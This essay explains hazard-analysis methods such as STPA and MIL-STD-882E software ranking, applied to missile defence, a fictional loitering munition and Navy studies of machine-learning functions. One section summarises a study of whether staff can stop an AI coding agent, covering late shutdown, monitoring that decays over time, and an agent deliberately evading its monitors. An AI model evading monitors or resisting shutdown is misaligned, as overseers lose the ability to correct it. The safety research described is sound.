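In the mid-2000s the US Missile Defense Agency faced a larger version of the problem behind the Tornado's loss. It was joining radars, command networks and interceptors from separate programmes, each with a safety effort for its own part. To analyse the combined system, the agency used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for unsafe commands anywhere in a system, including commands given when nothing has failed. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, had introduced the method a few years earlier.

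### The missile defence assessment

*A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes the work. Steven Pereira was the agency's safety officer for the Ballistic Missile Defense System, and Grady Lee and Jeffrey Howard worked for Safeware Engineering Corporation in Seattle. A "non-advocate" assessment is done by people who do not have to defend the design. This one was independent of the programmes building the parts, but not of the agency.

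The system combined sensors on Aegis ships, early warning radars, a command network and ground-based interceptors. Some of these were upgrades of equipment already in service. Joining them created interactions that the existing safety work did not cover, and managers needed to know how much risk remained before they accepted it. The team considered older methods a poor fit. They argued that fault tree analysis does not help an analyst decide which events to include or when the tree is complete.

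The team filled in a worksheet for every command that one component could send to another. They used it to consider how the command might be missing, unsafe, mistimed or stopped too soon, and whether that could contribute to an inadvertent launch. They then searched specifications, designs and test records for ways it could actually happen.

The published examples use a fictional interceptor system. Its fire control computer sends a command called Fire Enable to a launch station. Until the command arrives, the station rejects any launch task. A wrong Fire Enable therefore cannot launch a missile by itself, but it removes a barrier to launch.

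The first scenario begins with an operator's "weapons free" command, which makes the computer send Fire Enable if it holds at least one active track. The specification was unclear about when a track stops being active, so the analysts asked the developers. Operators could set tracks to lapse after a period without radar data, after the predicted impact time, or after a confirmed interception. The developers appeared not to have considered what would happen if an operator switched off all three rules. Old tracks would then stay active indefinitely, and an accidental "weapons free" would immediately enable live fire, even with no missile in the sky.

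The second scenario involves routine tests, in which a simulator replaces the interceptor. When live interceptors replace the simulator, the launch station reports the change and the fire control computer warns the operator. Until that report arrives, the computer can send a Fire Enable command meant for the test to a station with live interceptors. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) added a third scenario from the same work. The computer sends Fire Enable, then identifies the target as friendly and sends Fire Disable over a different channel. If Fire Enable is delayed and arrives second, the station stays enabled.

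In the first two scenarios every component works as its designers intended, so an FMEA would have no failed part to start from. The third could come from a failure, a slow channel or a design error.

According to Pereira and colleagues, the results informed decisions about accepting risk and helped the agency plan mitigations. These could include design changes, new test procedures and workarounds for operators. The 2006 paper does not give the size of the team, the length of the work or the number of scenarios, nor does it list the changes that followed.

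The figures usually cited for this case come from Leveson's lecture slides, *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (2019). According to the slides, two people unfamiliar with the system worked for five months in 2005, right before deployment, and found so many paths to inadvertent launch that the agency delayed deployment by six months. But the Los Angeles Times' *There's a flaw in the homeland missile defense system* (2017) reports that the first ground-based interceptors became operational in 2004, after the defense secretary exempted the agency from normal procurement and testing standards. If Leveson's date is right, the delay must have affected a later stage of deployment. The delay is much less well documented than the launch scenarios.

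### Safety as a control problem

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts STAMP with the model behind fault trees, in which one failure leads to another until an accident happens. Under STAMP, an accident happens when a system's controls fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits. Those controls include computers, operators, maintenance procedures and regulators. A broken part is one way to lose control, so STAMP includes the causes that older methods cover and adds others.

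In one example, a group of Navy aircraft was transporting missiles. The plan for a test called for one pilot to target the plane ahead and launch a dummy. The software had a feature that apparently no one there knew about: when the selected missile had a poor line of fire, it picked another. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software launched a live missile instead.

Each control loop contains a controller, the process it controls, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, its picture of the process's state, which is a set of stored values in software and a mental model in a person. Leveson attributes many accidents to process models that do not match reality, and gives the example of a pilot who mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and shoots at it.

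Both friendly-fire cases fit this description. Patriot's process model represented a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew based their own model on Patriot's display. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that every aircraft had landed. An analyst using STAMP would ask what feedback could have corrected each model in time, such as a direct link to battalion headquarters or a reliable count of aircraft still flying. In *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention*, an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, McCarthy (2013) applied STAMP to ground-based missile systems.

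Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and cannot be found by examining them one at a time. The same reasoning applies when an enemy has planted a false picture of the situation, and this is the basis of STPA-Sec, a security variant of STPA.

### The four steps, applied to the loitering munition

STPA has four steps, illustrated here with one command from the fictional loitering munition, "engage". The munition's targeting software sends this command to the flight computer to start an armed dive. For this example, the munition also has a radio link that carries video to the soldier and lets the soldier send "abort".

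**Define losses and hazards.** The analyst first agrees with the people who have a stake in the weapon which losses are unacceptable. Two are enough here: death or injury of civilians or friendly troops, and failure of the mission. The analyst then lists states of the whole weapon that would lead to those losses in the worst conditions:

- H-1: The munition dives, armed, at or near people or objects that are not intended targets.
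- H-2: The munition is armed when it is not attacking.
- H-3: The munition leaves an enemy vehicle free to attack the troops it should protect.

None of these hazards refers to a component. "Camera fails" would be a cause of a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that listing causes this early makes it easy to overlook others.

**Draw the control structure.** The analyst draws each controller above whatever it controls, with commands going down and feedback coming up.

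```
Commander
   |  down: orders, rules of engagement
   |  up:   reports
Soldier
   |  down: mission area, launch, abort
   |  up:   video, position, status
Targeting software
   |  down: engage
   |  up:   camera images, position, arming status
Flight computer
   |  down: steer, arm, disarm
   |  up:   speed, heading, switch position
Airframe and warhead
```

The diagram already shows information that a parts list would not. For example, the soldier must rely on the video alone when deciding whether to abort a dive, and the commander learns about the attack only from the soldier.

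**List unsafe control actions.** The handbook lists four types of unsafe control action. The fourth, stopping a command too soon or continuing it too long, applies only to continuous commands, so the example assumes that the software must keep sending "engage" throughout the dive. The table has separate rows for stopping too soon and continuing too long.

| How the command is unsafe | Example for "engage" | Hazard |
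|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Software does not give "engage" while a tank in the mission area is firing on friendly troops | H-3 |
| Given when unsafe | Software gives "engage" while the object in view is a bus | H-1 |
| Given too early or too late | Software gives "engage" two seconds after the last clear image, when a moving tank has drawn level with a bus | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | Software stops "engage" halfway through the dive, with the warhead still armed | H-2 |
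| Continued too long | Software continues "engage" after a bus has pulled up beside the tank | H-1 |

Every entry needs a context, because "engage" is safe in some conditions and dangerous in others. The context must describe the actual state of the world. "Software gives 'engage' when it has mislabelled a bus" would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes, the mislabelling. Whether the first row belongs in the table depends on the losses chosen. For example, the missile defence analysts left out a missing Fire Enable because it could not contribute to an inadvertent launch.

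The list resembles the questions in a functional hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E, but STPA also places each action in a context and a control loop. Analysts using STPA must also keep an unsafe action in the analysis even if a safeguard exists. In the Tornado case, two engineers could each have closed the hazard by relying on the other's system. This rule would have kept it open in both analyses.

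To trace loss scenarios, the analyst works backwards from an unsafe action to its possible causes, which include faulty equipment, a flawed decision rule, an unsafe order from another controller and a wrong process model. The analyst also looks for cases in which a controller issues a safe command but the equipment below does not carry it out.

For example, "gives 'engage' while the object in view is a bus" could occur if the neural network correctly labels a tank, which then drives behind a row of trees. The tracking software estimates where the tank will reappear and attaches the label to the first vehicle that comes out, which is a bus. Neither safeguard in the earlier fault tree would act, because the network labelled the tank correctly, the tracker followed its design, and the position is inside the mission area.

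The first requirement is simply the unsafe action turned around: the software must not give "engage" unless the object in view is an armoured vehicle. An engineer cannot build much from that, but the scenario leads to something more specific. At 15 metres per second a vehicle covers 7.5 metres in half a second, about the length of a tank, which leaves little time for another vehicle to take its place. A designer might therefore write:

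*If the targeting software loses sight of an object for more than 0.5 seconds, it must delete the object's label and must not give "engage" until the network has classified the object again in five new images.*

Engineers can test this with a tank, a bus and a screen of trees. But the new rule requires the software to stop "engage" if it deletes the label during a dive, and the table lists stopping halfway with an armed warhead as unsafe. So the flight computer needs a further requirement to disarm the warhead before the weapon climbs away. Analysts repeat the steps in this way as the design changes.

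In a different scenario, the same unsafe action occurs because the network scores the bus as an armoured vehicle from the first image. The analyst can require a second kind of sensor or a soldier's confirmation, but has no rule comparable to the half-second rule for the network itself.

### Comparisons with fault trees and FMEA

Leveson's slides summarise several comparisons on the same system.

| System | Older methods | Reported result |
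|---|---|---|
| Warning system of the UH-60MU Black Hawk helicopter | Standard civil aviation and MIL-STD-882E processes | STPA found the same causes, plus design flaws, human behaviour and integration problems |
| Positioning system of Navy escort vessels | Fault trees and FMEA | STPA found scenarios that the older analysis had missed |
| Nuclear power plant | Fault trees, FMEA and two others | Only STPA found an accident that had already happened at the plant |
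| Recalled medical device | FMECA, a form of FMEA that also ranks failures | FMECA found more than 70 causes, all single faults; STPA found more than 175, including combinations |
| Range extender for an electric car | Fault tree analysis and a related method | The older methods took three times the effort and found less |
| Japanese HTV cargo spacecraft | Fault tree analysis | STPA found every cause in the fault tree and many more |

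The nuclear comparison is the most persuasive as an experiment because the analysts, two graduate students who spent two weeks on it, did not know about the accident they were supposed to find. The escort vessels provide a different kind of test. They had collided with each other twice in trials, and an admiral rejected the STPA findings because the Navy had used probabilistic methods for 40 years. According to Leveson, the vessels ran into a submarine within two months of entering service, in a way the analysis had described.

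Leveson and Thomas go further and write that in every evaluation STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, with less work. That is a strong claim from the people who developed and teach the method, and the table describes most of the results in only a line or two. Counting causes is also a weak measure, since an analyst can split one cause into three. In the medical case, only nine of the 175 related to the harm patients had suffered. Some of the work is available in more detail, including the spacecraft study by Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*.

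At least one comparison by outsiders was less one-sided. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues analysed a car's collision avoidance system with STPA and then with FMEA, and reported in 2019 that the two methods gave similar results.

STPA also deliberately leaves out some useful information. According to Leveson's slides, FMEA covers failures that make a system unreliable but not unsafe, while STPA covers behaviour that is unsafe even though nothing is unreliable. An army still needs FMEA to work out how many spare arming switches to buy.

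### Labour, judgement and missing probabilities

Reports of how much work STPA takes conflict. Manzur Tirado, Brown and Valdez Banda (2020), in *Risk and Safety Management of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed methods for autonomous ships and judged STPA the best available, but described it as very resource-intensive and requiring long hours from experts. Leveson reports that it takes far less effort than older methods. They can both be right, because the effort depends on how much detail the analyst includes in the system diagram. STPA checks each command for four types of unsafe action, so a diagram with 100 commands has 400 combinations. If each has five contexts, the analyst must examine 2,000 entries, many of which will need several loss scenarios.

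The results also depend on the analyst, who has to decide where the system ends, what counts as a controller and which losses matter. An analyst who drew the boundary around a single Patriot battery, rather than all air defence in Kuwait, would have left out the aircraft's return routes.

The boundary also limits any claim of completeness. The handbook calls the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this claim covers only the categories. Pereira and colleagues considered an assessment finished once the team had examined every control action. This gives analysts a clear stopping point, which fault trees lack, but they can still miss a hazard if the diagram lacks an arrow or nobody thinks of the relevant context, such as a bus behind trees.

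STPA produces no probabilities either. Manzur Tirado and colleagues saw this as a practical obstacle in shipping, because without probabilities STPA cannot fully satisfy the Formal Safety Assessment, the risk assessment method that supports rule-making at the International Maritime Organization. Weapons have a similar problem. Even the fictional interceptor's specification required that inadvertent launch be "improbable", which a list of scenarios cannot establish. An official using the MIL-STD-882E matrix would still need a probability for each hazard from another source.

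Leveson answers that the missing numbers would be meaningless for much of the system. Failure probabilities assume random events, and neither a software design error nor a person's reasonable response to a false display is random in that sense. The Department of Defense already accepts this for software. But without frequencies, a manager with money to fix ten of 200 scenarios has to choose them by judgement.

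For weapons that use machine learning, the most important gap in the analysis is inside the neural network. An ordinary STPA diagram shows the munition's vehicle finder as one box, so the analyst can only describe what happens if its output is wrong. Leveson does not think STPA solves this. In a 2019 essay on nuclear weapons, Leveson called AI "unassurable" and wanted it kept out of nuclear command systems, arguing that new analysis methods would not make it trustworthy in the foreseeable future.

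### Adaptations for machine learning

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, tried to analyse the inside of learned components. They first surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with such components, mostly cars, ships and robots. None of the listed systems was a weapon. Twenty-nine of the papers modelled only the system in operation, although the cause of a network's error may be in its training data or design. In every paper, the smallest unit of analysis was a whole component.

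Their method, DeepSTPA, keeps the usual steps but expands the control structure. It adds the stages of a network's development (data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment), with the developers as controllers. It also divides the network into its layers, the successive stages of arithmetic between the image and the final output, and treats each layer's output as potentially unsafe.

They demonstrated it on an emergency braking system for cars that learns by trial and error in simulation, earning a numerical reward for good behaviour. One unsafe action was a developer designing an incomplete reward, such as one that left out a secondary goal. Another was a network layer examining the image too coarsely, which could lose information needed to brake.

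For the munition, the development loops look more useful than the layers. An analyst could add the team that selects training images, with "approve the training set" as its command. Approving a set with no buses photographed from above would then be an unsafe control action, which an engineer can check for before training starts. The layers are harder to use. To address one hazard inside the braking network, Qi and colleagues recommended more varied training data and better-designed rewards, among other measures. These are sensible, but a network trained that way can still mislabel a bus, and the layer diagram doesn't show which buses it would mislabel.

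The evidence that DeepSTPA works better than plain STPA is also thin. Qi and colleagues compared it with another team's STPA analysis of a minimal braking system. They rated the STPA results as "partially" comprehensive and gave their own a rating of "comprehensively", without counting hazards. They rated DeepSTPA high for both cost and difficulty, and plain STPA low.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a statistical model that warns of infection in premature babies, an insulin pump that learns a patient's needs, and software that generates images from text. Developers said they could control data and design choices but had little control over what a model learned. The researchers therefore drew system boundaries around the work of building and using each model rather than around the model itself. They called the resulting guideline PHASE.

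Two of their changes carry over well to weapons. The first concerns who is in control. The infection warning was supposed to advise doctors, but if a hospital required doctors to follow it, the software effectively became the controller. Similarly, a soldier who can abort the munition is above the targeting software in the diagram. If the commander punishes a soldier for aborting good attacks, the soldier may stop acting as a check, and the diagram should change even if the equipment stays the same.

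The second change adds a class of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or wider use leaves the existing safeguards inadequate. If engineers retrained the munition's network to recognise lorries as well as tanks, the half-second rule would still work as written, but many more civilian vehicles would resemble a permitted target. Ordinary STPA usually deals with systems whose capabilities stay fixed, so the analyst would need to reopen the analysis after each change.

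### Analyses of advanced AI systems

Researchers began applying STPA to the most advanced AI systems in 2025. Simon Mylius's work that year focused on the loss of a developer's intellectual property. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined whether staff at a generic AI company could still stop or reverse an AI coding agent's changes to the company's software. They first considered fault trees and FMEA but set them aside because both centre on component failures, whereas control could be lost gradually without a triggering event.

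The STPA model included only three controllers (a safety team, a software engineer and the agent), since a full model would have been too dense to use. One of the unsafe actions identified was the safety team shutting down an agent after it had already done harm. The team might receive the warning late, or receive it in time but act too late because of its own procedure.

The same delay could defeat the munition's "abort" command. Suppose a dive takes eight seconds and the munition can pull out only during the first five. A bus is visible from the start. The video reaches the soldier after one second, the soldier needs three seconds to recognise the bus, and sending the command takes two more:

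1 + 3 + 2 = 6 seconds

The abort command arrives one second too late, even though the radio, the soldier and the flight computer all performed as the designers expected. A requirement on total delay would expose the problem, but separate tests of the radio link and the soldier's reactions might miss it.

STPA had helped Carlucci and colleagues find weaknesses in the controls as designed. They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts look at how ordinary variation in several activities can add up to a hazard. This helped them describe how good controls could weaken over time as reviewers face more code, exceptions accumulate, and staff remove alerts that never seem to catch anything. A new model can also make the monitoring out of date immediately, because staff adjusted it to the old one. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it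 would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors.

The study relied on public documents, and its findings do not describe any particular company. Carlucci and colleagues expected other analysts to produce different diagrams and hazards from the same material. They declined to rank their hazards because nobody outside the companies has the incident histories needed to estimate how often each would occur. A military may have such records for its own weapons, such as the Gettysburg's log of its daily IFF failures.

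## The US Navy's trial analysis of machine-learning functions

STPA does not supply the probabilities that an official needs for the MIL-STD-882E risk matrix. For software, the standard avoids this problem by having engineers rank each function, and the rank determines how much analysis and testing the function must get. In 2021, three US Navy engineers examined how this would work for neural networks and other machine learning. They could easily rank the functions, but concluded that nobody could complete the analysis and testing required for the highest rank. Their main advice was to design weapons so that learned functions rank lower.

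### How the standard ranks software

Engineers first give each software function a control category. The table summarises the definitions in MIL-STD-882E, with examples from the fictional loitering munition.

| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything else to detect an error and step in | The network's label alone starts a dive |
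| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The label starts a dive, and a separate device has time to stop it |
| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, or information for critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection against each hazard | The software proposes a dive, and independent checks must agree before it starts |
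| 4, Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but no mishap follows if the operator does nothing | A display of the munition's remaining flight time |
| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | A record of the camera's hours of use |

"Autonomous" here describes a single software function, not a whole weapon. If a separate computer had to approve every dive, the munition would still be autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because no person would be involved, but its targeting software might no longer be in category 1. Since the category also depends on the surrounding system, engineers should reassess old functions when they connect them to a larger one.

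The category and the severity of the worst mishap together give a software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum work that engineers must do on the function:

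| Index | Minimum work | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

For the function that labels vehicles, the worst mishap is a death, so the severity is Catastrophic. If the label alone starts a dive, the function is in category 1, with an index of 1. Category 2 has the same index, so adding a device that might stop the dive does not reduce the analysis required. In category 3 the index is 2, and the engineers no longer have to analyse the code.

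The standard allows the military to field software that has not been fully analysed. If a programme leaves the work undone, its manager must either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that an official can accept the risk in the last column. For a function with an index of 1, that risk is High.

### Code coverage on a release rule and on a network

The standard does not specify how to analyse code. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' guide, *JS-SSA-IG Rev. B* (2018), has a more detailed task list that each programme can adapt. Several tasks measure coverage, meaning how much of the code's logic the tests have exercised. At an index of 3, the tests must run every statement. At 2, they must also make every condition, and every decision built from conditions, come out both true and false. At 1, engineers must also show that each condition can change the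 outcome of its decision by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

Suppose the munition's flight computer uses this rule:

*Release if the munition is inside its area AND the object is an armoured vehicle AND no abort has arrived.*

A programmer types OR instead of the second AND. The munition will then release whenever no abort has arrived, regardless of its location or what its sensors detect. The table compares the two versions.

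| Test | Inside area | Armoured vehicle | No abort | Correct rule | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | True | True | Release | Release |
| B | False | False | False | Hold | Hold |
| C | False | True | True | Hold | Release |
| D | True | False | True | Hold | Release |
| E | True | True | False | Hold | Release |

Test A alone can run every statement. Tests A and B together make each condition and the decision true once and false once, and the faulty rule passes both tests. For MC/DC, the engineers need tests A, C, D and E, because C, D and E each differ from A in one condition, and the faulty rule fails all three of those. Testing every combination would take eight tests, only four more than MC/DC. For a similar rule with ten conditions, it would take 1,024 tests, compared with 11 for MC/DC.

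The "armoured vehicle" condition comes from the neural network, where coverage means very little. In a common type of network, the code multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the results, replaces negative totals with zero, and repeats this layer by layer. The same short piece of code runs for every image, and its only branch may be the one that replaces negative totals. A single picture of a tank will normally produce both negative and positive totals, so one test can achieve full coverage. That test would still achieve full coverage if an engineer overwrote every weight with a random number, although the network could no longer tell a tank from a bus.

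An engineer could use a stricter measure and count every unit of the network as a separate decision. Tests could then show that each unit had been both zero and positive. But nobody has written down when a given unit should be zero, so the engineer would have nothing to compare the results with. Another of the guide's index 1 tasks has the same problem. It requires engineers to verify that every variable in safety-critical code has a predefined behaviour that serves the function's purpose, but the individual weights in a trained network have no such behaviour.

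Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), the three Navy engineers, similarly concluded in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that it "would likely be impossible to perform full LOR [level of rigor] tasking" for a learned function whose failure could be catastrophic. They also considered testing every possible input, which is feasible in theory for some designs but would take too long even for small systems. A 100-by-100-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

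The word "impossible" fits the analysis of variables and design better than it fits MC/DC. A contractor could truthfully report full coverage of a network after testing it on one image, and a reviewer who looked only at the percentage would approve it. Nagy and colleagues also warned that the lack of guidance would prevent learned functions from being certified. The standard is more permissive than that, because an official can still accept the High risk.

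### Two robots and a package

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which works on the Navy's weapon safety policy, paid for the study. The engineers began with a table of 25 concerns held by people with a stake in such a weapon. One was what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of a neural network that even its developer has trouble understanding. Others were whether a performance figure means anything apart from the training data, and what evidence a safety board should see. The table also describes a service member who assumes the AI is safe, and a programme manager who accepts the risk under pressure to meet a military requirement.

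Nagy and colleagues judged from this table that existing methods were inadequate. They then designed a fictional system, which they called a sandbox, to develop better methods. The design drew on real research at several naval commands. The study therefore did not test whether existing methods would miss a particular hazard.

In the scenario, two pickup trucks carry two identical robots part of the way to a person who is due to receive a package from each robot. The robots walk the rest of the way, following satellite navigation waypoints from a mission planner that uses machine learning. Close to the recipient, a switch transfers navigation to a neural network, which looks for the person's side profile in colour and infrared images. The developers have some real pictures of the recipient, but most of the training images are synthetic, including the rain, buildings and night lighting in the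 background.

The packages are hazardous, so delivering one to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. The network could cause this by mistaking a passer-by with a similar profile for the recipient. Poor timing could also contribute, because the recipient will not wait for a second package. If one robot arrives early, the other may find only strangers and give its package to one of them. A separate learning system adjusts the robots' speed and direction to keep them together. If the robots were munitions, the scenario would be two guided weapons timed to hit one target.

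The engineers found no gap in how the existing functional hazard analysis ranks software. Severity depends on what happens if the function goes wrong, and the control category depends on what else could prevent the mishap. Neither depends on whether programmers wrote the function or a neural network learned it. The engineers had difficulty with the work that followed the ranking.

### The revised templates

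Nagy and colleagues made six recommendations, three for each of two standard analyses. They added three columns to the functional hazard analysis table. In the first, an engineer records whether a function is an "AI type", based on a point score. A function scores one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated images, and another if they built it from a sample of a larger population, such as photographs of some tanks but not all. A function that scores above zero needs the extra analysis.

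This definition is broad. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, a later paper by Nagy (2022), gives the example of software that uses the word "high" for every altitude above some threshold. Patriot's stored description of anti-radiation missiles was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado, and on that reading it could earn a point although nobody trained it. The definition's breadth may be useful, since the extra questions would have suited Patriot too.

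In the next new column, the engineer explains why the function needs machine learning. If developers already have every input the function will ever receive, they can write ordinary code. In the last new column, the engineer explains why the function needs its autonomy. The engineer must record whether a person, or conventional hardware or software, could check the output. If neither could, the engineer describes the function's expected success rate, where its training data came from, and whether outsiders will review the data and the results.

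The other three recommendations concern the subsystem hazard analysis. The engineers kept the usual table of hazards and added a column and two sets of questions. The first set covers corrupted inputs. For the munition, an analyst might ask what happens if the camera link drops every tenth line of the picture, whether the network would need training on such pictures, whether the developers could make enough of them, and whether artificial ones would resemble those the real fault produces. The second set covers how the developers gather and organise training data, and whether that matches the way data will arrive in use.

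These are good questions to put to a developer before training starts, but few of them come with a standard for an acceptable answer. For example, an analyst asks whether there is enough training data, but the template does not define how much is enough. The published example is also an easy case. It analyses a part of the mission planner that sorts situations into five classes based on 17 attributes, using a method called naive Bayes. This method counts how often each attribute value occurs with each class in the training data, then combines those frequencies to pick the most likely class. An engineer can read every stored frequency. The engineers chose this method to keep attention on their recommendations rather than the algorithm, so the worked example does not cover the neural network that picks the recipient. The sandbox was still unfinished when they published.

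### Lowering the control category

Nagy and colleagues thought that, without new analysis techniques, the most effective approach was to make safety depend less on learned functions. Engineers can do this by reducing the severity of the worst mishap, which is hard for a weapon, or by adding independent checks that bring the function into category 3 and so move the index from 1 to 2, a less critical level. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists such redundancy among the basic tools of safety engineering.

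The lower index removes the requirement to analyse the code, but it doesn't help engineers understand the network. They must still analyse its architecture and design, and the Navy questioned in its table of concerns whether anyone can do that meaningfully. The argument for the remedy is that engineers need to know less about a function if something else will catch its errors, and this is sound if the checks are independent.

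Suppose a designer adds a second network to the munition, and the munition dives only if both networks label an object as an armoured vehicle. Each network mislabels one bus in 100, and for simplicity the munition sees one bus on every mission. If the errors are independent:

P(both mislabel the bus) = 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

But both networks use the same camera and learned from the same images, which included no buses with luggage racks. Suppose that 60% of the buses that fool the first network also fool the second:

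P(both mislabel the bus) = 1/100 × 60/100 = 60/10,000

In 10,000 missions the army should now expect 60 dives on buses instead of one. On the standard's example scale, the probability moves from Remote to Occasional and the risk from Serious to High. A diagram of the design would show the same two boxes feeding an AND gate in both cases, and a reviewer might give both an index of 2.

The definition of category 3 gives a careful reviewer grounds to object. It calls for independent mechanisms and redundant sources of safety-significant information, and a single camera is not a redundant source. The definition does not mention training data. A reviewer could ask the developers to run both networks on the same 10,000 pictures of buses. Each network would misclassify about 100. If the errors were independent, both networks would misclassify the same picture only about once, so 60 shared errors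 would show that the errors were not independent. The result would hold only for buses like those in the pictures.

Nagy and colleagues partly avoided this problem by suggesting a person or conventional technology as the check, rather than a second network. However, their questions don't ask whether the check depends on the same sensor. A soldier who watches the munition's video sees the same glare as the network. The soldier may also be too slow. Category 3 requires a response within any time-critical period, and in the earlier example the abort command arrived a second too late. The robots in the study would not be useful checks on each other either, because they are identical and a stranger who fools one is likely to fool the other.

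A better check would use different information. A laser scanner that rejected anything longer than 11 metres would prevent a dive on a full-size coach, regardless of the camera image, but it would not protect a minibus, which is shorter. The mission boundary is easier to protect because an engineer can write a rule for it that uses data from a second navigation source. Networks are used to recognise tanks because no one can write a complete rule for what a tank looks like. Independent checks are therefore weakest for target recognition, the function that most needs them. An opponent may also be able to defeat both checks at once, a problem that belongs with cyber-induced hazards.

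### Fourteen tasks for learned functions

The sandbox project ran for two years, and Nagy turned its results into fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI. Contracts could require the first nine through a new document, the AI development plan. The 2022 paper calls training data the "Achilles heel" of buying AI systems, because no official guidance covered how much data is enough or whether simulated data is acceptable. Nagy's slides of the same title list the tasks, which cover five stages from requirements to final testing.

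| Tasks | What engineers do |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Decide whether the function is an AI type, and justify using AI and giving it autonomy |
| 4, 7 and 14 | Work through questions on development, data sets and the choice of algorithm |
| 5 and 6 | Rank the attributes that should identify each class, and group them by importance and availability |
| 8 | Set aside randomly chosen test data before any developer uses it |
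| 9 | State how much data may be missing or sparse, and the success rate expected with it |
| 10 to 12 | Measure errors by class, at different thresholds, and on new data compared with training data |
| 13 | Complete the revised subsystem hazard analysis |

Unlike MC/DC, most of these tasks concern the data and the errors, where a network's behaviour can be studied. In Tasks 5 and 6, for example, experts might rank a turret and tracks as the best signs of a tank. If the tanks in the training images all stand on muddy ground, a network could learn to identify tanks by the mud, and the ranking gives engineers a reason to check for that. This check is easier with the planner's 17 named attributes than with an image in which nobody has labelled the turret.

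Task 10, a table of errors that engineers call a confusion matrix, shows how much depends on the choice of classes. Suppose a test set has 500 armoured vehicles and 500 other vehicles, including 20 buses. The network gets everything right except ten of the buses:

Accuracy over all images = 990/1,000 = 99%

Accuracy on other vehicles = 490/500 = 98%

Accuracy on buses = 10/20 = 50%

If the table has only two classes, "armoured" and "other", the engineers will see a 2% error rate and may be satisfied. They will find the problem only if someone has thought to count buses separately.

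Engineers choose one of five confidence levels, which determines how many of the tasks they do. The top level includes all fourteen tasks at all five stages, and the bottom level only the first four. The levels describe how confident the developers want to be in the function. They are not derived from severity and control category, as levels for ordinary software are, so readers cannot tell from the slides which level the munition's network would need. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reported that an AI criticality index was still under development in a draft revision of the standard.

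Nagy also treated deliberate attacks on learned functions as outside system safety, while noting that they affect confidence in a model. This follows the division of labour in the Pentagon's rules. The tasks came from work on the fictional delivery system, and neither the paper's account of the project nor the slides report a trial on a real weapon.

### Hazard analysis of training data

Four engineers working with the US Army's Aviation and Missile Center proposed applying hazard analysis to training data in *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that most checks on training data count how often each attribute appears. Counting gives a shortage of red cars the same weight as a shortage of school buses, though only the shortage of school buses is likely to get people killed. They suggested asking, before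 anyone collects data, what harm could follow if each attribute were missing or wrong, and using the answers to decide what to collect first.

One way to do this is an FMEA in which the data take the place of the components. A row for the munition might look like this:

| Data | Failure | Effect on the network | Effect on the weapon | Worst severity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses seen from above | Missing from the training images | Scores a flat-roofed bus as an armoured vehicle | Dives on a bus in the mission area | Catastrophic | Collect such images before training; otherwise bar missions near roads |

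In an ordinary FMEA, the analyst could list the failure "network mislabels bus" but would have no cause to enter for it. In the Navy's trial analysis, the analyst has a plausible cause and a way to address it, but still no failure rate. Carter and colleagues would add probabilities only where data for them exist.

The trial analysis used CV-HAZOP, an existing study of computer vision, as an example of such a table. It had 1,469 entries. Its experts combined places where something can go wrong with guide words, then recorded the consequence and the risk. For instance, applying "less" to the light source would make an analyst think of dusk. Developers can compare their data with the list and address the gaps by adding new or synthetic images or by restricting the rest of the system. They should report any remaining gap to the authority that certifies the software.

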